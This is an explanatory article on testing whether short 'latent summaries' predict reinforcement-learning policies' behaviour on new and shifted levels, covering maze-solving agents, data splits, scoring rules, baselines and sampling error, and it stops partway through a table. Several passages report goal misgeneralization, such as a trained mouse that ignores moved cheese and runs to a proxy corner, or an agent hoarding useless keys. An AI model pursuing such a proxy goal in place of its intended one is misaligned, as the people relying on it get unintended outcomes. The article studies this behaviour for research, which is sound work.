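# Testing latent summaries of reinforcement learning policies on shifted and perturbed environments

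## Policies, latent summaries and kinds of shift

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase them. The result is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The policy is usually a neural network with millions of weights, and inspecting them reveals little about what the agent will do. A latent summary is a short vector of numbers used in place of the weights to predict behaviour. The numbers might represent, for example, how much the agent values each colour and shape of object. Researchers can often fit such a vector to recorded behaviour, but it may not predict behaviour once the environment changes. They have studied this problem mostly with small agents in mazes, platform games and simulated control tasks.

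### Agents, rewards and levels

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and takes an action, such as a step up, down, left or right. The policy assigns a probability to each action given the observation. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, a number defined by the designers. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point. Training aims for a high return. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

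A level is one instance of an environment, such as one maze. Most of the environments discussed below use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level at random from a seed, a number that determines all the random choices. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setup in Procgen, a set of arcade-style games. Researchers train the agent on 200 fixed seeds and then measure its return over the full range of seeds. The training distribution is the distribution from which the training levels are drawn.

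The running example is a maze game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a related network, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. The walls differ from maze to maze, so memorizing a route is of little use, but heading for the top right earns nearly the same reward as looking for the cheese. The corner is a proxy for the rewarded goal because it is at or near the cheese on training levels, though it can be far from the cheese on other levels.

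### From a policy to a few numbers

A summary of the mouse might hold two numbers, $c$ for the value of cheese and $k$ for the value of the corner. Predicting behaviour from these numbers requires a prediction rule, a function that takes the summary and a level and returns a probability for each action or outcome. One simple rule scores each destination by adding up the values of its features, and makes the probability of arriving there proportional to $e$ raised to that score. Arriving nowhere has a score of 0. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a rule of this form for mazes that contain coloured shapes.

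When the cheese lies in the corner, there is a single destination with the score $c + k$, and the predicted chance of reaching it is

$$\frac{e^{c+k}}{1 + e^{c+k}}.$$

A summary with $c = 4$ and $k = 0$ and one with $c = 0$ and $k = 4$ both give 98%. If the cheese is elsewhere, the probabilities of cheese, corner and neither are proportional to $e^c$, $e^k$ and 1. The cheese-valuing summary then gives the cheese a 96% chance and the corner 2%, and the corner-valuing summary gives the reverse. Training episodes determine only the sum $c + k$, however many an observer records, but behaviour on the new maze depends on the two values separately.

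"Values" is shorthand here. The numbers describe what the agent tends to do, and the description can be accurate even if nothing in the network corresponds to a preference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines goals so that behaviour can be consistent with a goal even if the network contains no representation of it.

Fidelity is how closely predictions made from a summary match the policy's behaviour on a stated set of levels. The set must be stated because the two summaries above are equally good in training but cannot both be good once the cheese moves. The summary also has to be short because, as Brown and Young point out, the network's complete set of weights would trivially capture its behaviour. Their summaries have ten numbers, compared with 4.8 million weights in their networks.

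### Where the numbers come from

Researchers can derive a summary of a policy from its behaviour on training levels, its network, or its training history. The choice may make little difference on the training levels, but it matters when the levels change, because each source leaves different questions about the policy unanswered.

A summary can be fitted to behaviour without access to the network, but it then inherits the ambiguity of $c + k$. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity when two goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the extent of the problem for an idealized agent that takes the best action according to an internal model of the world, where that model is right about the effects of the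 agent's actions in training. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. They construct two internal models that agree on everything observable in training but favour opposite treatments once a second drug holds every patient's blood pressure at one value. In other cases the training data do rule out some decisions, and more readily when the new condition was already common in training. But if the agent knows only that some part of the environment has shifted, and not how, an observer of its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

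A policy's network contains everything that determines its response to a given observation, so in principle it can show how the policy would act in situations where its behaviour has not been observed. In practice, extracting that information requires learning how to interpret the network. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025) describes a model that compresses each policy's weights into as few as two numbers, from which it can rebuild a working policy. The quality of the compression depends on the collection of policies used to train the model, and it is poor for behaviour that is rare in that collection.

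Researchers can also study a network's activations, the values its units take while it processes an observation. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the maze network that track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most probable action at a fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Replacements from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. This is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse's actions, but not that they account for all of the cheese's effect, since moving the real cheese steered the mouse more reliably than editing the channels did.

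Activations can also carry information that is useless on a new level. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how well a network's activations identify the agent's current training level. They proved an upper bound on how much return drops outside the training levels, and this bound rises the better the activations identify the level. A summary built from such activations could be accurate partly because it recognizes particular training mazes, and it would lose that part of its accuracy on a maze the network had never processed.

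A summary based on training history does not require observing the finished policy. Brown and Young compute theirs from the sequence of objects that an agent learned to reach, using a method they call latent policy gradients. The method first has to be calibrated on the behaviour of other agents, so it relies on similar training having similar effects. It also gives the same summary to all agents with the same listed history, even if their random initial weights differ. Shah and colleagues name random initialization as one factor that can determine which of several equally successful policies training produces.

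### Kinds of shift

The mildest change is a new level from the same generator. In the mouse's maze, the walls change but the cheese stays near the top right. A level is held out if it was not used to train the policy or to fit the summary and its prediction rule. Success on held-out levels shows that neither the policy nor the summary depends on particular mazes, but it doesn't show whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner.

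A policy visits only some of the states available to it. A mouse that runs straight to the top right of a maze never sees most of the dead ends at the bottom left, although it could walk into them. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish on-policy states, which a policy normally visits, from off-policy states, which some other policy could reach from the same start. An experimenter can produce off-policy states by forcing a few random actions and then returning control to the policy.

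Unreachable states are valid positions in the game that no sequence of actions leads to. In Witty and colleagues' small grid example, the agent moves one column to the right at every step, so it can never reach the upper-left corner, although it could reach the goal from there. Which states count as unreachable depends on the starting states. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) defines reachability relative to the training levels. A maze with a new background colour is then unreachable, even if it comes from the same generator as the training mazes, because no action changes the background. Most new mazes would be unreachable under this definition. For grading shifts by severity, it is more useful to ask whether the generator could ever produce the state. The training generator could not produce a maze with two pieces of cheese, for example. Off-policy and unreachable states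 are both perturbed states when an experimenter creates them by altering a situation that the policy normally meets.

Changed dynamics are a larger shift, because the same action now has a different effect. On a slippery floor, for example, one step might carry the mouse two squares. Witty and colleagues class such changes as transfer learning rather than generalization, arguing that the rules of movement define which states exist. Tests with changed dynamics are less common than tests with new layouts. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state and 19 varied the dynamics.

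Finally, the generator may change so that pursuing the proxy more often fails to achieve the true goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this shift. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, with margin $C$, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the true goal. The shift raises the share of distinguishing levels from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in deployment, and the worrying case has $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1. Moving the cheese does not always produce a distinguishing level, because a mouse heading for the corner still collects any cheese on its way.

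This change comes last because it affects exactly what a summary fitted to training behaviour leaves undetermined. It can look smaller to a person than a slippery floor, since the walls, colours and movements stay the same.

### Two ways for a policy to fail

An agent that earns little reward after a shift may no longer be doing anything sensible (a capability failure), or it may be competently pursuing an unintended goal (goal misgeneralization). Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties.

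Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a calculation. They compare how probable the agent's path is if it comes from something pursuing one of a set of candidate rewards with how probable it is if it comes from an arbitrary fixed rule with no goal. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the goal-directed hypothesis fit better on average and that reward be low. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of goal-directedness above 99.9% to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that had memorized a route and got stuck from a new start. The definition's weak point, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, is that it never specifies what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise they count the failure as one of capability.

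### Earning reward and being predictable

A drop in return after a shift measures the policy's performance, not how well its summary still predicts the policy's behavior. Witty and colleagues made a similar distinction when they measured an agent's total reward separately from the error in its estimates of future reward, though those estimates came from the agent itself and not from an outside summary.

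In the easy case, a mouse was trained in mazes with cheese in random places. Its summary has a high $c$ and a $k$ near zero. In new mazes it still reaches the cheese, so its reward stays high and the summary's predictions stay accurate. Reward and accuracy can also both drop, as they do for the policy with the memorized route. That policy reached its goal every time from the usual start, so a summary that assigns the goal a high value would have looked very accurate. From a new start, the policy gets stuck even though the summary predicts that it will reach the goal.

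A policy can also do well while its summary is wrong. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which their mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it went to the cheese in roughly 71% of them. A summary that put all its weight on the corner would have fit the training mazes but been wrong in most of these, even though the mouse was earning its reward. Predictions based on three distances in each maze, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time. The mouse's tendency to choose the cheese evidently depends on how near the cheese is, and no fixed pair of values for the cheese and the corner can express this unless the prediction rule takes distance into account.

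Conversely, a policy can fail exactly as its summary predicts. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese away from the corner, their mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. A summary with $c = 0$ and $k = 4$ predicts both that behaviour and the lost reward, so its fidelity is high on the levels where the policy does worst. Even a capability failure can be predictable if the prediction rule includes an outcome for it. Strongly negative values for both cheese and corner describe well a policy that wanders at random and rarely reaches either, because the rule then puts nearly all the probability on reaching neither.

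## Stating the claim, splitting the data and scoring the predictions

To test a claim that a summary describes a policy, researchers need to specify the behaviour to predict, the policies and levels the claim covers, and the score that would count as success. For the mouse, a testable claim might be that the values $c$ and $k$ predict whether a newly trained mouse reaches the cheese or the corner first in mazes with the cheese moved, at least 80% as well as values fitted directly to those mazes. Researchers should make these choices before running the test, because afterwards they can often find some combination of behaviour, levels and score that makes the summary look good.

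### What the summary should predict

The usual prediction targets are the agent's next action, its route, the object it reaches and its total reward. One vector can be used to predict several of them, but accuracy on one does not guarantee accuracy on another. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to condense recordings of an agent's past episodes in small grid worlds into a vector. The network used this vector and the agent's current situation to predict the agent's next action, the objects it would collect and the squares it would later occupy.

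Predicting next actions supplies the most data, since every step of every episode is a test, but most of these tests are easy. A mouse in a corridor has only one way forward, so summaries that name different destinations still predict the same next move. If the mouse reaches the cheese in 20 steps, and the route to the corner differs only at the last step, a summary with the wrong destination predicts 95% of the steps correctly. Mini and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the fork where the two routes separate.

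Whole routes are harder to predict than single steps because one wrong step makes the whole prediction wrong. With 95% accuracy per step and independent errors, a 20-step route is predicted correctly only 36% of the time. Some of these failures don't matter. For example, if two routes to the cheese are equally short, the mouse's choice between them isn't evidence of what it values.

The object an agent reaches is the prediction target most directly related to its goal. The definition of this target has to cover every episode, including those in which the agent reaches no object. Brown and Young record which of two objects an agent reaches first, and count the outcome as "neither" if the agent has reached neither object after 200 steps.

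Total reward is a natural prediction target for someone choosing between policies. *π2vec* (Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) summarizes robot-control policies by the features of the states each policy is likely to visit, and uses the summaries to predict the returns of held-out policies. The target must still be chosen carefully, because predicting how much reward a policy earns differs from predicting which policy earns more. In one simulated assembly task, *π2vec* predicted returns without any policy's return having been measured, and its average error was about eight times the full range of returns. Yet it ranked the policies better than a standard method whose average error was a third of the range (a rank correlation of 0.36 against 0.13, both with wide margins of error).

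A summary can also predict reward perfectly but be wrong about which object the agent seeks. Suppose a maze contains a red gem and a blue gem, each worth one point, and the episode ends when the agent takes either. An agent that always takes the red gem earns one point. A summary that represents the blue gem as the agent's goal correctly predicts one point, but predicts the wrong gem every time.

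Langosco and colleagues produced a less artificial case in a game where an agent earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A summary that assigns value only to chests would predict the correct total reward whenever the agent opened them all, but it would not predict the detours. Sometimes the agent earned less reward because it spent the rest of the episode chasing the pictures of its collected keys at the edge of the screen.

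### What to hold out

The data form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each level. Each cell records how one policy behaved on one level. Researchers use some cells to fit the summary and its prediction rule, and keep the rest for the test.

Holding out columns at random tests the same policies on more levels of the same kind. If the generator takes only a seed, this is the only possible split by level. It supports only the claim that the summary does not depend on particular levels.

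To test a claim about other kinds of level, researchers need to hold out whole types, so they need a generator with features they can control. Kirk and colleagues distinguish values inside the training range, values outside it, and familiar values in new combinations. If the fitting mazes contain red crosses and blue rings, a red ring is a new combination. A summary that adds a value for colour to a value for shape makes a definite prediction about the red ring, which tests whether the values add. If the cheese was never more than 10 squares away in the fitting mazes, a maze with the cheese 20 squares away tests whether the prediction rule works beyond that range.

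The rule that predicts best on a random split may not predict best on new types of level. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews a comparison of this kind for people's choices about risk. Flexible machine-learning methods beat economic models when the test data came from the same setting as the fitting data, but the economic models did better when the test involved different lotteries.

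Holding out rows tests whether the prediction rule works for new policies. The summary of a new policy must not draw on its behaviour on the test levels, because that behaviour is what the rule has to predict. The new policies also need to be of the kind that the claim covers. Rabinowitz and colleagues created populations of agents with random habits. In some populations each agent nearly always repeated one action, while in others the agents varied their actions more. The network learned what was typical of its training population, and they measured its error in predicting agents from a different one. After seeing an agent step left once, a network trained on the repetitive agents gives a high probability to another step left, which is a poor prediction for an agent that varies its actions.

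The most demanding split removes both rows and columns, and tests only the cells where the policy and the type of level are both new. Biologists face the same problem when they predict interactions between pairs. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* follows a proposal by Park and Marcotte to sort test pairs into four classes, because accuracy differs between them. The classes depend on whether both members of a pair, only the first, only the second or neither appeared in the fitting data. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* similarly tests the same models on random drug pairs, pairs with one new drug and pairs with two. Scoring each class of policy and level separately would show whether a rule has trouble with new policies, new levels or only the combination.

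### How test data leak into the prediction rule

A level that a policy never trained on may still be in the data used to fit the prediction rule. In their cross-validation, Brown and Young divide 298 agents into four groups, fit the rule's 57 settings, which all agents share, on three groups, and test on the fourth. The test covers 276 pairs of objects, all of which also appear in the fitting data with other agents' responses. Two of the shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, appeared in no agent's training, so the rule's settings for them can only come from behaviour in the shifted mazes. This split supports a claim about agents with new training histories, but not about new objects. Brown and Young also fit the rule on agents with one stage of training and test it on agents with two, which again changes the agents but not the object pairs.

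Brown and Young hold out a quarter of the pairs to check whether one score per object can describe an agent's choices. Each of the 24 objects belongs to 23 pairs, so an object in a held-out pair still appears in about 17 pairs in the fitting data. This makes the split a good test of whether the agent's choices are consistent, but not of how it responds to a new object. To test that, researchers would have to remove every pair that contains the object, and the rule would then need some other way to relate it to familiar ones.

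Related policies cause a similar leak. Ninety-six of Brown and Young's two-stage agents are retrained copies of 12 first-stage agents, so a random split puts closely related agents in both the training and test sets. Holding out all the copies of a first-stage agent together would prevent this. Information also leaks when researchers use test results to choose the summary's length or features. As Liang notes, the usual remedy is to make such choices on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score.

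### Four scores

Suppose that a policy's behaviour has $K$ possible outcomes, with observed frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and predicted probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$. Brown and Young report four scores for predictions of this kind. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is based on the ratio of observed to predicted probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

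Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum, and the Brier score averages the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - q_k|, \qquad \mathrm{BS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

All three are zero for a perfect prediction, and larger values are worse. Directional accuracy is the share of test cases in which the summary correctly predicts which of two objects the agent reaches more often, meaning $q_1 - q_2$ has the same sign as $p_1 - p_2$.

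For example, suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in 70% of episodes, the corner in 20% and neither in 10%, while its summary predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. The KL divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085.$$

The total variation distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2+0.1+0.1) = 0.2$, so the predicted probability of any outcome or group of outcomes is off by at most 20 percentage points. The Brier score is $(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02$. Some authors sum the squares without averaging, which would give 0.06. The direction is correct, since the summary also gives the cheese a higher probability than the corner.

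A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the Brier score and the logarithmic score as examples. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and on average it ranks predictions in the same order as KL divergence. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports the criticism that this score has no upper limit and is sensitive to small changes in the prediction. If an outcome occurs 10% of the time, lowering its predicted probability from 1% to 0.1% adds about 0.23 to the KL divergence, more than twice the whole divergence in the example above. Total variation changes by less than 0.01. If the prediction gives zero probability to an outcome that does occur, the KL divergence is infinite.

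Total variation is easier to interpret but can be misleading with few episodes per level. If the mouse runs each maze only once, the observed frequencies are all 0 or 1, and the distance is 1 minus the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. For a mouse with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, predicting those probabilities gives an average distance of 0.46. Predicting the cheese with certainty gives 0.30, so the overconfident prediction scores better.

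Directional accuracy ignores confidence, so predictions of 51% and 99% count the same. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes this point about the zero–one score, which cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of one half. Brown and Young set aside the episodes that reached neither object, then leave out near-ties, where the observed rates in the remaining episodes differ by less than 10 percentage points. Their formula always counts a uniform prediction as wrong because it favours neither object, so uniform predictions score 0%, although random guessing would score about 50%.

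Excluding the "neither" episodes can be useful for the other scores too. In the example, the observed split between cheese and corner becomes 78% to 22%, the predicted split becomes 62.5% to 37.5%, and the KL divergence falls from 0.085 to 0.054. The remaining error is only in the mouse's predicted preference between the two, not in how often it reaches either.

### Baselines, ceilings and the recovered share

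A KL divergence of 0.085 is only informative when compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is a uniform prediction, which gives every outcome the same probability and has a divergence of 0.297 in the example. A stronger one predicts whatever most policies do on that type of level. If nearly every trained mouse goes to the corner, this baseline will be accurate without any information about the individual mouse. Predictions made from a summary have to be more accurate than this baseline to show that the summary's numbers are useful. With KL divergence, the baseline should use the average frequencies of the outcomes, because predicting the most common one with certainty would give an infinite divergence if any other outcome occurred.

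The baseline sometimes has to account for outcomes an agent reaches by accident. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and then tested it with the coin in random places. An agent that simply runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin on the way, so they measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. A summary that gives the coin no value should predict this rate rather than zero.

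A ceiling estimates the best accuracy that a summary could achieve, or equivalently the lowest error. One way to obtain it is to fit the summary directly to the policy's behaviour on the shifted levels. The share of the possible improvement that the original summary recovers is then

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{summary}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

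where each $E$ is an average error on the same test levels. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposed this measure for economic models under the name "completeness". If a direct fit in the mouse example had a divergence of 0.02, the recovered share would be $(0.297 - 0.085)/(0.297 - 0.02)$, or about 76%. The share depends on the score, as the same example shows with a perfect ceiling:

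| Score | Summary's error | Uniform baseline's error | Share recovered if the ceiling's error is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.085 | 0.297 | 71% |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.367 | 45% |
| Brier score | 0.020 | 0.069 | 71% |

The share can also be negative. Suppose a mouse behaves exactly as $c = 4$ and $k = 0$ predict, but the summary swaps the two values. Once the cheese moves out of the corner, the summary's KL divergence is 3.79, against 0.92 for a uniform prediction. The summary does much worse because it puts most of its probability on the wrong object.

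Comparing different ceilings helps locate the source of an error. Brown and Young fit one ceiling with ten values per agent, one for each colour and shape, and another with 24 values, one for each object. If the second fits much better, adding separate values for colour and shape misses something that no choice of ten values could capture. Liang describes a more general ceiling, a lookup table that stores the best prediction for each distinct case. It requires many observations of every case, which is feasible in a laboratory or a simulator. Researchers should report the ceiling's error along with the share, because a summary might match the best fixed pair of values for a mouse and still predict poorly if the mouse's choice depends on its distance from the cheese.

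A good direct fit is also less impressive if the prediction rule could fit almost anything. To measure this flexibility, economists generate random patterns of behaviour and check how closely a model can match them. The restrictiveness score is 0 for a model that can match any pattern and 1 for one that does no better than a simple baseline. Liang cites a score of 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries for a popular version of prospect theory, a model of choices about risk. Its good fit to those choices may therefore come largely from flexibility. *Theory as data compression* (2026) presents restrictiveness as a complement to completeness. Researchers could apply the same check to a prediction rule for policies.

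The remaining comparison is between the summary's scores on shifted levels and on training levels. Raw errors can be misleading because some levels are easier to predict. If the mouse reaches its destination 98% of the time in training, even a crude summary will have a small error there. Computing baselines and ceilings separately for the training and shifted levels makes the comparison fairer.

### Sampling error

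Observed frequencies are noisy because they come from a limited number of episodes. Miller (2024) sets out the relevant statistics for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If an outcome occurs at a rate $p$ in $n$ independent trials, the standard error of the observed rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 episodes and a rate of one half, this is 0.05, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. KL divergence can't be negative, so even a perfect prediction has a positive expected divergence from a finite sample. With three outcomes and 100 episodes, this is roughly 0.01, so a difference of that size between two summaries may be due to noise.

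More episodes on the same levels make these rates more precise, but they do not show how the policy behaves on other levels. Suppose a mouse's chance of reaching the cheese is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across mazes. With 100 episodes in each of 100 mazes, the standard error of its average rate over all such mazes is about 0.029. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give 0.005, nearly six times too small. That figure would be correct for one episode in each of 10,000 different mazes. Miller found errors of this kind in real data. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large.

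Policies need the same treatment, because one unusual policy affects every cell in its row. For a complete table of $R$ policies and $C$ levels, the variance of the average score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{level}}^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2}{RC},$$

where the three $\sigma^2$ terms measure variation between policies, between levels and between individual cells after allowing for the other two. Resampling single cells, as an ordinary bootstrap does, divides all three terms by $RC$. With 20 policies and 200 levels, the contribution from policies then comes out about 200 times too small. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses a better method. The researcher draws $R$ policies and $C$ levels at random with replacement, recalculates the score from the cells where they meet, and repeats this many times. The spread of the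 results gives a standard error that is usually slightly too large. No bootstrap is exact for such tables, but *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two factors, such as policies, object pairs and maze layouts. If some policies are retrained copies of the same network, the whole family should be drawn together.

When two summaries are compared on the same policies and levels, it is better to calculate the difference between their errors in each cell and resample the differences. Both summaries tend to do badly on the same difficult levels, and taking differences cancels much of this shared variation. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

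Resampling cannot add variation that is missing from the data. A test of one network on thousands of mazes gives no estimate of how other networks would behave, even ones trained in the same way. Brown and Young trained many agents, but only one for each training history, so their data cannot separate the effect of the history from the effect of the random seed.

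## Testing on new levels from the same generator

A summary can look accurate only because researchers test it on the levels used to produce it. Testing on new levels from the same generator rules this out while leaving the rest of the environment unchanged. A summary that fails this test is unlikely to predict behaviour under larger shifts, most of which also involve new levels.

### Separating the seeds

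The researcher fixes the generator's code and all its settings, such as difficulty. They then draw separate sets of seeds for training the policy, fitting the summary and its prediction rule, and testing the predictions.

In Procgen, the first seed and the number of seeds determine a set of levels. OpenAI's published training code has one command for training on 500 levels and another for training on a different 500, starting at seed 1,000. A researcher could train a policy on seeds 0 to 499, fit its summary on seeds 1,000 to 1,499 and test it on seeds 2,000 to 2,499. Drawing seeds at random from a large range works almost as well. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained one CoinRun agent on about 2 million levels out of $2^{32}$ possible seeds. A random test seed has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one of the training levels.

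With this split, the policy has trained on neither the fitting levels nor the test levels, so a clearly higher error on the test levels means that the summary or its rule has overfitted. However, researchers often fit summaries to behaviour on training levels, and this split does not show whether the policy behaves differently there. To find out, they can fit the summary on half of the policy's training levels and score it on that half, the other half and new levels. KL divergences of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.15 respectively would mean that the summary carries over to other training levels but that the policy acts differently on new ones. Divergences of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15 would mean that the summary has overfitted.

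The sets of levels also have to be equally difficult. Sets drawn at random from one generator differ in difficulty only by chance, but sets chosen in other ways can differ more. *Witness* (2026) uses several puzzle games and compares a model's training layouts with held-out layouts that have the same rules. In one game, before any reinforcement learning, the model completed an average of 2.06 levels in the training set and 3.69 in the held-out set. Someone who compared the two sets only after training could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

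### Training and test levels in Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games. To measure generalization at the hard setting, it trains an agent on 500 levels for 200 million steps, then tests it on the full distribution of levels without further training. The full distribution includes the training levels, but they are a negligible share of it. For the easy setting, the paper recommends the commonly used 200 levels and 25 million steps of training, which takes about 3 hours of GPU time instead of 24.

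They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalize at around that number. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, reports that agents need 500 to 1,000 training levels in every game to reach that point. When OpenAI's researchers varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on the training levels.

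The 2018 study reports exact success rates for CoinRun and for RandomMazes, a game in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it. Each rate is an average over several agents, with 10,000 episodes for each agent.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
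| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

In RandomMazes, the gap between training levels and new levels disappeared only with 128,000 training levels, when agents solved about 99% of both. So the number of levels a policy needs varies widely between games, and a training set large enough for one game may leave a policy for another game dependent on particular levels.

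### How memorized levels inflate fidelity

Suppose a summary of a RandomMazes agent gives the goal a high value, and so predicts that the agent will reach it in every maze. For agents trained on 1,000 mazes, this prediction is right 92% of the time on training mazes but only 68% of the time on new ones. Results on the training mazes overstate the summary's accuracy because the agent has learned things about those mazes that help it reach the goal. An observer who sees the agent only in those mazes cannot tell whether it has memorized a route or could also find the goal in a new maze.

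Policies that look alike on training levels can differ in how much they have memorized. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, agents with a small network solved 98% of those levels and agents with a larger one solved 99%, so summaries of how often each agent reaches the coin in training would be almost identical. On new levels, the agents with the small network solved 71% and those with the larger one solved 80%.

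In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where completing one level led to the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but their performance on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

The prediction rule can memorize levels too. If the researcher has recorded one run per maze, a rule could recognize each maze and predict whatever the mouse did there. It would be right about every recorded run but would have no basis for a prediction in a new maze. It could also do poorly on a second run through the same mazes. If the mouse reaches the cheese with probability 0.7 in every maze, the two runs agree, and the rule is right, in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases. Always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese would be right 70% of the time.

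A rule based on a network's activations can identify levels without access to their seeds. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. An overfitted network might use the presence of three objects to identify level 1, then reject the triangle because that is the correct action there. Such shortcuts are a greater risk in activations from the critic, which estimates future reward, than in those from the policy. In their Procgen experiments with separate policy and critic networks, the critic's activations carried 35% more information about the current level than a shared network's, while the policy's carried 20% less.

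### Predicting the mouse's choices

In 2023, Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether their mouse would reach the cheese in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each maze feature by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The coefficients therefore summarize the policy, and the logistic formula is the prediction rule.

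They fitted the regression on 8,000 random mazes and validated it on 2,000 others. With four distances as features, it was right in 83.3% of the validation mazes, compared with 69.1% for always predicting cheese. They chose these distances from eleven candidate features by checking which ones reduced test accuracy when left out. If they used the same 2,000 mazes for this selection, the 83.3% is biased upward, but probably only slightly because there were so few candidates.

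Two members of the team, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, published a more careful analysis a month later. They generated 10,000 runs, each in a different maze, and kept the 5,239 whose maze had a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. According to the team's later paper, they also dropped mazes with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five area, where it had always been in training. They repeatedly split the remaining mazes at random, fitting the regression on 80% of them and validating it on the other 20%.

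| Features | Average validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| Best single distance: straight line from the cheese to the top-right area | 77.5% |
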